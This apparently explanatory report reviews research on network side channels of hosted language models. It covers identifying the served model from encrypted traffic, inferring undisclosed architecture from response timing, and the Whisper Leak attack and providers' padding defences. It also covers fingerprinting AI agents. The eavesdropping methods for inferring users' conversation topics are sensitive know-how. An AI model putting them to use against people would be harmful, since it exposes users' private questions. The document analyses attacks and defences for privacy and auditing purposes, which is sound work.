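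A dishonest host, however, might keep the software and change the model. If the messages include a model name, the host would presumably keep sending the advertised one. A classifier that relied on the length of the name would then wrongly support the host's claim. To rule out this reliance, researchers would have to run different models under the same name and on the same software, and measure how accurate the classifier still is.

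### Different wording, temperature and number of models

In the next tests, Pouryousef and colleagues kept the server the same but added instructions before and after each prompt, without changing the task. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5%.

The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Accuracy was 75% at a temperature of 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80% at 1.5. It did not steadily rise or fall with temperature, and the researchers suggest that the effect depends on the prompt and the reply.

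These drops are a point in favour of the method, because they show that the classifier was also using features of the replies themselves, which changed. Labels added by the server would have stayed the same however the user worded the question, so a classifier that used only those labels would not have been affected.

The researchers present rewording prompts and changing the temperature as light defences for users who want privacy, but they tested these against a classifier trained only on the original settings. Someone who expected reworded prompts could train on those too. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried this with four models, using prompts that told every agent to browse in the same way. These prompts cut the F1 score from 92% to 44%, but retraining raised it to 96%. Most of the loss had come from the mismatch between training and test data, and the identifying information was still there.

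A customer testing a service can choose the prompts, and often the temperature, so they should be able to avoid a mismatch more easily than an eavesdropper can. But the customer doesn't control everything that reaches the model. Li and colleagues point out that providers may transform prompts or change default settings without changing the model's name. A host's hidden instructions could have much the same effect as the rewording in the benchmark, and the customer would see only that the traffic no longer matched.

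Adding more candidate models reduced accuracy less, from 98.5% with five candidates to 92.2% with 20, where guessing would be right 5% of the time. A simpler classifier that used 35 statistics, mostly overall measures of size and timing, fell from 76% to 48.8%. The detailed statistics clearly improved accuracy, although both tests included only models that the classifier had trained on.

### What kind of question the user asked

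The same traffic can also reveal something about what the user wanted, because the reply depends on the question. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each model to sort interactions into the six prompt categories. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

The classifiers could learn a lot from the prompts alone. A typical summarization request took up 1,388 bytes, because it included the text to summarize, while a typical mathematics question took up about 78. The classifiers were right 51.7% of the time when they used only the user's side of the traffic. That result is weak evidence of how they would perform in real use, since people can ask long mathematics questions and short questions of every other kind.

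The researchers therefore concentrated on the replies, which gave 67.4%. Adding the user's side back lowered the figure to 65.1%. Recall was highest for summarization, at about 80%, and lowest for code, at about 53%. The classifiers most often mistook code for mathematics. Answers in both categories tend to have several steps, and their timing was very similar.

Timing was the most useful single kind of information here. It gave 55.4% on its own, compared with 49.1% for packet size. For identifying models, sizes did much better than timing. This difference fits the idea that the server and the model leave a fairly fixed pattern of sizes, while the task affects how the reply unfolds over time.

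The 67.4% figure is an average over ten models, and results for individual models varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Each category also had only ten prompts. Ten coding questions are a small sample of what programmers ask, so accuracy on real conversations could be quite different.

### How far the results reach

Pouryousef and colleagues tested models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters on one server that they controlled. They did not test a commercial cloud service, although their title includes "Cloud LLM Services". A commercial provider may spread a much larger model over many machines and handle requests from thousands of customers at once. Providers can also hide message sizes, which the benchmark's classifier relied on heavily. OpenAI, for example, adds filler by default to even out the size of its streamed messages.

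The benchmark is also a closed-world test, meaning that the classifier has trained on every model it is asked to identify. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured how much this can matter with their web-browsing agents. They left one model at a time out of the training data and scored how well the classifier could flag it as unknown, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For most models, the score was only somewhat above 0.6. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had trained on it, with an F1 score of up to 96%. When it was left out, the classifier did worse than guessing at flagging it on three of the four sets of tasks. This is a serious weakness for a customer who suspects a substitute but doesn't know which one.

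The researchers also assumed that an observer can tell exactly where each interaction begins and ends, since they split the traffic using recorded start and end times. A real observer might see overlapping traffic from a user with two conversations open, or from an AI tool running in the background while the user types. A customer who sends the test prompts would not have this problem.

Research on website fingerprinting gives mixed evidence about how much such conditions matter. Shadbeh and colleagues mixed their own visits to chosen web pages with traffic from real Tor users. When about one visit in eleven was their own, the best classifier had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 92.2%. So a method that works in the laboratory can also work against real background traffic. However, their observer ran one of Tor's entry points and could separate pages that a user loaded at the same time,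 an advantage that someone watching a VPN would not have.

The age of the training data may be a bigger problem. In *Beyond a Single Perspective*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained website classifiers on traffic from a single day and tested them on later traffic, using recordings made between March 2024 and July 2025. The best method scored 69%, though such methods often exceed 90% in controlled tests. The websites had changed between recordings. Hosted AI services change too, but the benchmark doesn't test classifiers on later traffic, and only the researchers could update the server it used.

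## Inferring undisclosed model design from response times

The classifiers in the 2025 and 2026 studies can only identify models they were trained on. In July 2026, two groups tried instead to infer properties of an unknown model from its response times. Majidi, Mireshghallah and Taram (2026), in *Leaky Language Models*, inferred how Google was running Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their estimates of the design of Meta's Llama models were usually close. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis and colleagues describe NightVision, a method that estimated the size of 32 open models, with an average error of about half the true size for the larger ones.

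Estimates this rough might be enough to detect that a provider had swapped a large model for a tiny one, but not to identify a model's version. Sometimes even perfect measurements wouldn't be enough to identify the version, because several versions may share one design. Both groups took their measurements as a customer could, by sending requests and timing the answers.

### What providers don't publish

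A large language model is a stack of similar layers, each of which does a round of calculation and passes the result to the next. The number of layers is the model's depth. Between layers, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is its width, which researchers call the hidden dimension. Most of a model's parameters are in the layers, and their number grows with the depth and with the square of the width:

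parameters in the layers ≈ constant × depth × width²

Meta has published the design of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Multiplying the number of layers by the square of the width and by the model's constant, about 13, gives about 7 billion parameters. The tables that convert between tokens and lists of numbers account for the other billion.

A model's depth, width and size affect what it can do and what it costs to run. Companies that withhold these figures usually say that training is expensive, so they don't want to help competitors, and that attackers do better when they know more about a model. Similar reasons apply to serving methods. A competitor who knew a model's size and how the provider ran it could estimate the cost of each reply, and from that the profit margin.

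Some services used to let customers adjust the scores that a model gives to possible tokens and see the resulting probabilities. In 2024, two research groups showed that this was enough to calculate the model's width almost exactly, and major providers then removed or restricted the feature. Response times are harder to withhold, and a Stanford audit had already used them to infer the basic type of one OpenAI model.

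### Why speed depends on the text

Response times also reflect how the provider runs the model. With speculative decoding, they depend on the words of the reply. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, which takes little longer than generating one token. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token. The draft model then starts guessing again from there.

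Suppose the reply so far is "The library opens" and the draft model guesses "at nine in". The large model accepts "at nine" and replaces "in" with "on". This produces three tokens in one pass instead of the three passes that ordinary decoding would need. If the large model accepts every guess, it adds one more token.

According to *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026), the inventors of speculative decoding reported speed-ups of two to three times without changing the probabilities of different replies. In practice the wording can still vary slightly. In *Speculative Decoding* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues found that replies were not always identical with and without the method, and attributed this to tiny rounding differences in the calculations. Such rounding differences also appear without speculative decoding when a server changes how many requests it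 processes together.

The gain depends on how often the large model accepts the guesses. If it accepts each one with the same probability *a*, and the draft model guesses *k* tokens at a time, then

average tokens per pass = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

With three guesses at a time, an acceptance rate of 80% gives about 2.95 tokens per pass and a rate of 40% gives about 1.62. The same model on the same machine would therefore write predictable text nearly twice as fast as surprising text.

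In practice, acceptance rates vary considerably within a single reply, between requests and between tasks, as Liu and colleagues found when they ran several kinds of speculative decoding on the serving program vLLM. One simple kind, which reuses phrases from the prompt, worked unusually well for editing code, where much of the output repeats the input. Carlini and Nasr tested questions designed to expose a gap in ability between a model with 7 billion parameters and a draft model with 1.5 billion. Where the gap is wide, the draft model predicts the larger model's output poorly, which slows the reply.

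*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) compares the resulting privacy risk to Spectre, a flaw in computer processors. Those processors also predicted their next steps, and the timing of wrong predictions leaked secret data.

Other customers affect the timing too, because a server processes many requests in a batch. When Liu and colleagues increased the batch from one request to 128, the speed-up from speculative decoding for Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems fell from 1.73 times to 1.21, because the large model had less spare capacity for checking guesses that it would then reject. Kozyrakis (2026) points out in *Cadence* that every request in a batch waits for the same pass to finish, so guesses made for one customer can delay the others. In one pass with 112 requests, speculative decoding raised total output by 13% but slowed 26% of the requests.

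A new draft model can therefore change the rhythm of the replies, just as new hardware can, while their wording stays statistically the same.

### Gemini's draft model and Llama's layers

Using only the generation times of individual tokens, Majidi and colleagues concluded that Gemini 2.5 Flash used speculative decoding, with a draft model that had a context window of about 128,000 tokens.

Such a limit could plausibly affect speed. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *OWL* that existing drafting methods predict much less accurately when the input is long. One popular method, EAGLE3, did so badly that it slowed generation to 0.81 times the normal speed. A draft model that can't take in the whole conversation is likely to have similar trouble.

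The result concerns Gemini's serving system and reveals little about the large model that customers pay for. Google could replace the draft model at any time, and it does not publish the details outsiders would need to check the figure. Still, the result shows that customers can learn about an engineering choice without access to the provider's machines.

The researchers also tried to infer a model's depth, width and number of attention heads (the parts of each layer that relate tokens to one another). More layers add steps that the computer must do in order, and wider layers add parameters to read and arithmetic to do in each step. In tests on Llama models, the top ten guesses included a nearly correct design more than 90% of the time.

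Response times naturally yield a list of guesses, because quite different designs can run at similar speeds. By the formula above, a model with half the layers but 41% more width has about the same number of parameters. The list would be useful to a competitor who wants a rough idea of how a rival builds its models. It would be weak evidence for a customer trying to show that a service was not running the advertised model. The customer would have to show that the advertised model was not on the list and was too different from every guess for any of them to be a "nearly correct" description of it. The researchers could tell which guess was closest because Llama's design is public. A customer could not do this with a secret design, and the unknown hardware would add to the doubt.

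### NightVision needs more than timing

NightVision relies partly on the probabilities a model assigns to tokens as it generates text, so it needs a service that reports them. A model with a width of 4,096 calculates the scores of all its possible tokens from 4,096 numbers, so the scores can vary in only about that many independent ways. With enough probabilities, NightVision can estimate the width from this limit. It then estimates the depth from the width and the time the model takes to start answering, and the size from the depth and width.

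The 32 test models came from Alibaba, IBM, Meta, the research institute AI2 and Hugging Face, and had between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The width estimates were off by 23% on average. They were exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12, but the hardest cases were off by 49% to 64%. Mixture-of-experts models were easier to estimate, with an average error of 9%.

For models with more than 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and size were off by about 53% on average. That figure assumes an accurate width, which an outsider would not have. When Ellis and colleagues used NightVision's own estimates throughout, the average errors were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for size. Oddly, depth came out better this way, but the two averages may cover different sets of models. The large error in size is less surprising, because size depends on the square of the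 width. If the width is 23% too high and the depth is right, the layers will seem to have 51% too many parameters.

The size estimates for individual models were sometimes much closer, off by about 14% for Qwen2.5 7B and 18% for AI2's OLMo 3 7B. For models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, errors in depth and size often exceeded 100%. The time a small model takes to start answering depends less on the calculations that NightVision assumes take up most of that time.

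The method requires more than 200 billion tokens per model. Timing uses only 10 million of these, and the rest are for probabilities. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, timing would cost $10 and the whole method more than $200,000. Spending more on timing would help little, since more measurements hardly improved its accuracy.

Ellis and colleagues ran the models themselves on a single graphics card, one request at a time. They also transferred their timing estimates between two kinds of NVIDIA card, and the average error stayed at about 50%, but this required measurements from other models on the new card. A customer of a commercial service may have no other models to measure on the same hardware. The customer would also share that hardware with other customers, and the tests did not include shared use.

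### Too rough to name a version

The table gives the published designs of several models of similar size, as listed by Ellis and colleagues.

| Model | Depth (layers) | Width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 7.30 billion |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 3,584 | 7.62 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 8.03 billion |
| Granite 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 8B | 40 | 4,096 | 8.17 billion |
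| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 4,096 | 8.19 billion |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 4,096 | 9.65 billion |

With a 53% error in either direction, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B could be anywhere from 3.8 to 12.3 billion parameters, a range that includes every model in the table. With a 25% error, the depth estimate could be anywhere from 24 to 40 layers, which also includes every model. The four versions of IBM's Granite have the same depth, width and size, so even perfect estimates would be the same for all four.

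Fine-tuning also leaves a model's design unchanged, so measuring its depth and width cannot distinguish a fine-tuned model from its base. A method that compares traffic with recordings of known models may still identify the version. The classifier in the 2026 benchmark, for example, could distinguish MegaScience from the Qwen3 model it is built on.

Size estimates are better suited to detecting a crude substitution, such as a host advertising a model with 70 billion parameters and delivering one with 8 billion. With errors of up to 65%, the estimate would be at least 24.5 billion for the advertised model and at most 13.2 billion for the substitute. But 65% is an average, so some errors will be larger, and NightVision was not tested on models with more than 30 billion parameters.

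Measurements of recent commercial models are also mixed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how the delay before a reply grows as the prompt gets longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt of 100,000 delayed the reply by 0.14 seconds, and adding them to a prompt of a million delayed it by 0.32 seconds. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the extra delay was 0.13 seconds in both cases. Epoch AI infers that Anthropic's models rely much less on full attention, in which the model compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the prompt's length.

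This separates two families of models, but versions within a family are harder to tell apart. GPT-6 Sol had almost the same pattern of delays as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a customer relying on this test would miss a switch between them. GPT-6.1 Sol took 77% longer than GPT-6 Sol to start answering a prompt of about 50,000 tokens, but 13% less time with 850,000. A customer might notice that change, though better serving software could also alter the delays. Claude Opus 5 gave much noisier results than the other models, and Epoch AI suspects that queues and the routing of requests between machines cause much of the noise in such measurements.

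### What a customer needs to know

A customer can find out whether a provider has changed the model by comparing the service with its own earlier behaviour, though the cause of any change would still be unclear. This takes far fewer tokens than reconstructing the design, including the number of layers. Epoch AI sent between 30 and 112 requests to each of the four models in its main comparison.

A provider could settle much of this by naming the exact model version and announcing changes, without revealing the model's depth, width or serving method. Its interest in secrecy is a good reason to withhold the design, but not to be vague about which model it is delivering. Regulators may have better grounds for wanting the design itself, since a model's size affects both its capability and its cost. If they can legally demand the design in confidence, they would get an exact answer without publishing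 anything that would help a competitor.

A customer's estimate that a secret model has 60 layers also proves nothing if the provider has never said how many it should have. Estimates are more useful with open models, because the customer can compare them with the published design. The case for secrecy is also weaker for open models, since the host's only private information is how it runs the model.

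But the host can limit the evidence by no longer reporting token probabilities, as many services already have, or by adding small delays to blur the timing. Ellis and colleagues argue that providers who want to keep their designs secret will have to defend against timing attacks as well as restrict probabilities. Those defences would also make it harder to check for substitution. The restrictions that followed the 2024 discoveries have already made it harder. NightVision needs between 12 and 190 times as many tokens as the earlier method to estimate a model's width to within 30%, and an auditor has to pay for them just as a competitor would.

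## Whisper Leak and the providers' response

An eavesdropper can learn about a customer from the same traffic that the customer might use to check on a provider. In November 2025, McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft published Whisper Leak, an attack that can often detect from encrypted replies whether someone has asked a chatbot about a chosen topic. Four providers changed their services in response. Their main defence, padding, makes topics harder to detect but doesn't hide them completely. There is no known published test of whether padding also hides the model.

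### Reconstructing replies from token lengths

In 2024, many services sent each token in its own unpadded message, so an observer could work out each token's length in characters from the message sizes. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) gave the first warning of this in *What Was Your Prompt?*, where they used those lengths to guess the words. In their example, a user asks whether a rash is contagious, and the assistant answers, "I need more details about your rash." Their program recovers the sentence with one mistake, replacing "more" with "some", a word of the same length.

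Lengths alone leave a huge number of possible sentences. The researchers note that "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun, has nearly 800,000 grammatical solutions. To narrow the possibilities, they trained a language model to turn a list of lengths into a likely sentence, and gave it each guessed sentence as context for the next. They also trained it on sample replies from the assistant they were attacking, because chatbots have recognisable styles and reuse stock phrases.

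The method accurately reconstructed 27% of replies and inferred the topic of 53%. It worked on real encrypted traffic from OpenAI and Microsoft, through both a browser and an API. The user's question usually travels in a single message, which hides the lengths of its words, but the reply often makes the question easy to guess.

Cloudflare responded in March 2024 by adding a string of random length to each streamed token in its AI products. OpenAI's API used to send exactly two tokens per packet, but later began to vary the number. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) suspect that this change was a simple countermeasure, though they say the reason is unclear.

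Hiding the lengths of packets doesn't hide when they are sent. Carlini and Nasr (2024) used the timing of encrypted replies to distinguish topics such as medical advice and coding help, with precision above 90% on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language. The security expert Bruce Schneier reprints their abstract in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) combined packet sizes with timing to predict private details in medical and financial conversations, with 50% to 90% accuracy on ChatGPT.

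### One topic among thousands of questions

McDonald and Bar Or wanted to know whether an observer could still recognise a topic when a service grouped its tokens. They chose the legality of money laundering as the topic and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it, from "Is it a no-no to launder money?" to questions about legal precedents. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. For comparison, they also sent each model 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora.

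The researchers put extra spaces in different places in the questions each time so that the providers would not return cached replies. They trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and timing of the replies, and held back 20 of the 100 money-laundering questions for testing. The classifiers therefore had to recognise new wordings, though these were similar to the 80 they had trained on.

Whisper Leak's main score summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect classifier gets 100%. The paper reports that the classifier scored above 98% on 17 of the 28 models, but its results list only 12 above 98% and one at exactly 98.0%. Seventeen are above 97%. The classifier could therefore identify the topic very well for most of the models.

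The table shows seven of the models and the researchers' estimates of how many tokens each service put in a message. The last three columns give the precision the researchers projected if about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering.

| Model and host | Tokens per message | Best score | Precision at 5% recall | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
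| Mistral Large, Mistral | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus, Alibaba | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 6.0 | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 17.7 | 84.0% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Nova Lite, Amazon | 2.2 | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

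Sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a perfect score, while timing alone reached 64% at best. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent many tokens at once, timing alone did slightly better than sizes.

Grouping tokens probably helped to protect the Gemini models, but it can't be the whole explanation. Amazon's Nova Lite was the hardest model to attack even though it sent only about two tokens per message, and Alibaba's Qwen was easy to attack even though it sent more than four.

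### What 100% precision means for the person being watched

If a government monitored a million conversations with a chatbot, 100 of them about a forbidden subject, a classifier with 20% recall and 100% precision would identify 20 of the 100 and flag no others. A person who asked about the subject once would have a four in five chance of escaping notice. Someone who asked in five separate conversations would have about a one in three chance, if the classifier's misses were independent.

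The researchers projected 100% precision at 20% recall for 17 of the 28 models, and at 50% recall for eight of those. In their summary for Microsoft's security blog, McDonald and Bar Or describe the threat as practical but warn that the precision figures are projections from limited data.

The limits are serious, because precision at these odds depends almost entirely on how rare false alarms are:

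precision = recall ÷ (recall + 10,000 × false-alarm rate)

Several of the projected figures recur, including 10.5% at 50% recall and 2.3% at 10% recall. The formula gives both figures for one false alarm in about 2,340 unrelated conversations, which is a fifth of the 11,716 questions. Each test therefore probably used about 2,340 unrelated conversations, and "100% precision" probably means that none of them caused a false alarm.

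A test of that size is too small to show that false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000. A classifier that averaged one false alarm in every 2,340 conversations would have more than a one-in-three chance of raising none in the test. At a recall of 20%, its real precision would be about 4.5%, so more than nine in ten of the people it flagged would have asked about something else. Because 17 models had the same result, luck is unlikely to explain all of them, but the 100% precision for any one model is much less certain than it looks.

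A less precise classifier could still do harm. Investigators might use it to choose whom to watch more closely or, if they are careless, treat every alarm as proof.

The test also made the observer's task easier than it might be in practice. The researchers used one narrow topic, money laundering, and few of the random Quora questions would have been close to it. Distinguishing it from a related topic such as tax evasion would presumably be harder. Each conversation was a single question and answer, recorded on a cloud computer without other traffic mixed in. The observer also needed training data from each service.

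But a determined observer could collect far more data. The researchers recorded over 121,000 conversations with GPT-4o on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the classifiers kept improving as the training set grew. Longer conversations might also reveal more, though the researchers didn't test them.

### Which providers acted

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying companies in June 2025 and delayed publication until November to give them time to respond. They say they notified 28 providers, although the 28 models they tested came from only 11 hosts. All their main results date from before the fixes.

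| Provider | Fix reported | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 | Random text of varying length in each streamed message |
| xAI | August 2025 | Not described |
| Mistral | September 2025 | An extra field with a similar effect to OpenAI's |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | The same kind of padding as OpenAI's, for models hosted on Azure |

Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied despite repeated messages. The researchers don't name either group. The other hosts in their tests were Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Groq and Lambda, but a company missing from the list of fixes didn't necessarily refuse to make one. Some of these services already grouped their tokens, and any of them may have added defences since November 2025.

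OpenAI's padding is on by default. According to *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a documentation page for one of OpenAI's software libraries, the padding adds "a small amount of overhead", and customers can switch it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their software and OpenAI. LangChain's *ChatCompletionStreamOptions*, a reference page for a popular toolkit for building AI applications, describes the same default for an older OpenAI interface that many programs still use.

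McDonald and Bar Or recommend that users choose a provider that has added defences, turn off streaming where possible, use a VPN and avoid sensitive subjects on untrusted networks. A VPN leaves most of the reply's traffic pattern visible, so it's unlikely to hide everything about the topic. Turning off streaming removes the pattern of individual messages but still reveals the reply's total size. In the 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, the reply's volume was enough to pick the question's category from six options 37% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

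### What each defence leaves behind

Padding disguises the size of each message, grouping tokens gives the observer fewer and less detailed messages, and injecting fake packets obscures both size and timing. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was easy to attack and hard to protect. They measured padding on live traffic from Azure and simulated the other two defences on recorded traffic from OpenAI's service.

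| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data per message |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

These reductions look small, but the researchers say Microsoft's padding lowers the risk enough that they no longer consider it practical. Their projections help explain why. In the main test, GPT-4o mini on Azure scored 93.4% without padding, close to its score with padding in the later test. Its projected precision at 10% recall was only 2.3%, so nearly all of the alarms would have been false. But the two tests used different data, and the researchers give no such projection for padded traffic. They also work for Microsoft, so they were judging their own company's fix.

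Random padding hides the size of each token, but it leaves the timing unchanged, and the overall distribution of sizes can still differ between topics. Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models the researchers tried than on GPT-4o mini, and they don't know why. They estimate that grouping at least five tokens per message removes most of the risk. Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent 4.4 tokens per message in real use, were still easy to attack.

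Grouping also makes the reply less smooth. Few readers would notice groups of five tokens, but Gemini 1.5 Flash used groups of about 55. At 50 tokens a second, the first token in a group of that size would be delayed by more than a second.

When the classifier used only packet sizes, adding fake packets cut its score for xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90% to 72%, but made no useful difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers still prefer this method to sending packets at a constant rate, because it doesn't delay the real tokens. Delay is usually a more pressing problem for providers than bandwidth.

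*When Speculation Spills Secrets* describes a stronger form of padding that makes every message the same size. It tests speculative decoding, where the number of tokens in a message depends on how many the draft model predicted correctly. A classifier could usually use that pattern to tell which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked. Even when the researchers padded every token to the same length, the classifier was right more than half the time, because a message with three tokens was still bigger than a message with one.

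Grouping tokens from several rounds of guessing cut the classifier's accuracy by up to 50% without adding data. Randomly padding the whole message cut accuracy by 70% but made the contents up to 8.7 times larger. Padding every message to one fixed size cut accuracy by 98% but made the contents 230 times larger.

The 230-fold increase applies only to a message's contents, so the effect on total traffic depends on how much wrapping the message already has. A five-byte token would grow to 1,150 bytes. If the service already adds 400 bytes to each token, the whole message would become nearly four times as large. That would be expensive for a company with a billion users, but streamed text is small compared with video.

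### Padding that stops halfway

A provider's padding protects only the connection that carries it. Many people use AI through another company's application, such as a medical or legal chatbot. Like a gateway, the application sends the text on to the user over a second connection. If the application sends one token at a time without padding, someone on the user's Wi-Fi can see the token lengths again.

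Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of delivering AI services and found full defences only in the chatbots that the large providers run themselves. The websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini grouped and padded their replies into packets of several thousand bytes. The same companies' APIs grouped tokens, typically about two at a time, but did not pad them.

The researchers then tried to identify which of ten diseases or ten types of legal clause a conversation was about. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

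| Service | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o through OpenAI's API | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| A separate chatbot built on GPT | 92.0% | 89.2% |

The classifier did better on the separate chatbot than on the API because the chatbot's software split the grouped tokens up again. A simulated chatbot whose supplier padded its replies was no better protected, and the classifier was about 90% accurate for both subjects. The researchers then reconstructed whole conversations, and report recovering about 70% of the information in them on average.

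*NetEcho* states that OpenAI's API had no padding, which conflicts with OpenAI's documentation and with the fix that McDonald and Bar Or date to August 2025. The paper came out in October 2025, so Zhang and colleagues may have recorded their traffic before the change. Their finding about separate applications doesn't depend on whether the API had padding, because OpenAI can't pad a connection that another company controls.

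Zhang and colleagues blame the slow adoption of padding partly on compatibility. Most AI services copy OpenAI's message format, and an extra field can break software that isn't written to handle it. Popular tools for building chatbots also lacked support for padding. OpenAI's decision to add padding to its own format may make it easier for other providers to do the same.

### Do the defences also hide the model?

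Providers introduced padding to hide what people talk about, and whether it also hides the model is an open question. Pouryousef and colleagues discuss padding, grouping and fake packets as defences against model identification but tested none of them. Alhazbi and colleagues released their study of commercial models in February 2025, months before OpenAI and Mistral made their fixes. Their classifier used packet sizes as well as timing, so it could be much less accurate on the same services today.

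In the 2026 benchmark, the sizes of the bursts in a reply were enough to identify the right model out of ten 87% of the time, and the gaps between packets were enough 59% of the time. If padding hid every size but left the timing unchanged, an observer could probably still do much better than guessing.

Some defences might even make the provider easier to recognise. The services in the Whisper Leak tests sent anywhere from one token to about 55 per message, and OpenAI and Mistral pad their messages with different fields. An observer could learn these patterns, but they would be less useful for telling apart two models from the same company that used the same settings. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash and its smaller version both sent about 55 tokens per message, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 18.

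Padding shouldn't make it much harder for customers to check which model they are getting, because their software can discard the extra text without losing the reply or its timing. Grouping and added delays obscure the timing for customers too. A provider that wants to protect its users and still let them check its service therefore has a good reason to prefer padding.

### How knowing the model helps an eavesdropper

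Two models can give the same answer but leave different traffic patterns. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's model splits "severability" into pieces of five and seven letters, while GPT splits it into pieces of two, three and seven. An eavesdropper who expected DeepSeek's pieces would misread GPT's. Models also differ in writing style, which is why Weiss and colleagues improved their reconstructions by training on replies from the assistant they were attacking.

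The topic studies treat the model or service as known. McDonald and Bar Or collected data from each service separately, and Pouryousef and colleagues trained a separate topic classifier for each model. Zhang and colleagues assume that the observer can identify the model first, citing the 2025 study by Alhazbi and colleagues. Neither Whisper Leak nor the 2026 benchmark tests a topic classifier on traffic from a model it wasn't trained on, so it isn't clear how much accuracy an observer would lose by guessing the wrong model.

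An observer often wouldn't need to identify the model from its traffic. The observer can usually tell which company runs the service from the address on the packets, and anyone who can open an account with the same service can ask it questions and record the replies as training data. Identifying the model would be most useful when the observer can't open an account, as with a company's private chatbot, or when a service offers several models and the observer doesn't know which one the user chose.

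## Recognising AI agents and their users from traffic

An ordinary chatbot answers a question with a single streamed reply. An AI agent may call its model many times to complete one request, using tools between calls such as a search engine, an image generator or another company's database. These steps differ in how long they take and how much data they move, so an agent's encrypted traffic has more structure than a single reply. In October 2025, researchers used that structure to identify which of 50 agents a simulated user was talking to, with about 87% accuracy. They also tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they use, but this relied on invented users and a small survey, not on real traffic.

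The 50 agents all ran on ChatGPT, so the classifier distinguished between applications on one company's service. An observer could therefore learn a lot about a user without knowing which model produced the replies.

### Pauses, pictures and websites

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* presents a method called AgentPrint. Its recordings show how much an agent's traffic depends on the task. When an agent makes a picture, it first sends a short text description, then almost nothing while the image generator works, then a large burst of data. An agent that draws diagrams sends a text outline, calls an outside service once and goes quiet for a long time. A conversation without tools produces a fairly even flow.

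Where an agent's tools run also affects what an observer can see. ChatGPT's agents call their tools from OpenAI's servers, so someone watching the user's connection sees only the pauses and the results. An agent on the user's own computer contacts each website directly, and the observer can often see the sites' names. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) found that research agents contacted between 70 and 140 sites for a single question. People may run such agents at home or at work to keep their questions private, but the list of sites can reveal what they asked.

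Jeong and colleagues had a language model guess the original question from the list of sites the agent visited. In a test with 20 questions, its guesses scored 0.77 for matching the question's purpose and 0.42 for overall similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the timing of the visits made no consistent difference, so the attack is closer to reading someone's browsing history than to the other methods of traffic analysis. Most of the visits were unnecessary, since the agent's reports were about as useful with only a tenth of the sites. That reduction also lowered the score for purpose to 0.61.

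The websites an agent visits can also recognise it. In a controlled test, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026, *Whose Agent Are You?*) distinguished six web agents from one another, from people and from ordinary crawlers without a mistake.

### Fifty agents on one service

AgentPrint targeted GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build by adding instructions, files and tools. More than 755,000 existed in October 2024. The researchers chose 50 popular ones that used tools, which together received about two-thirds of all visits to the top 500. They used an automated browser to hold 7,311 conversations with these GPTs. For an open-world test, they added 428 conversations with 166 other GPTs.

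The table gives the average of the agents' F1 scores, with every agent counting equally. Guessing among 50 agents would score about 0.02.

| Traffic the observer could see | Only the 50 known agents | Unfamiliar agents included |
|---|---|---|
| Between the user and ChatGPT | 0.824 | 0.812 |
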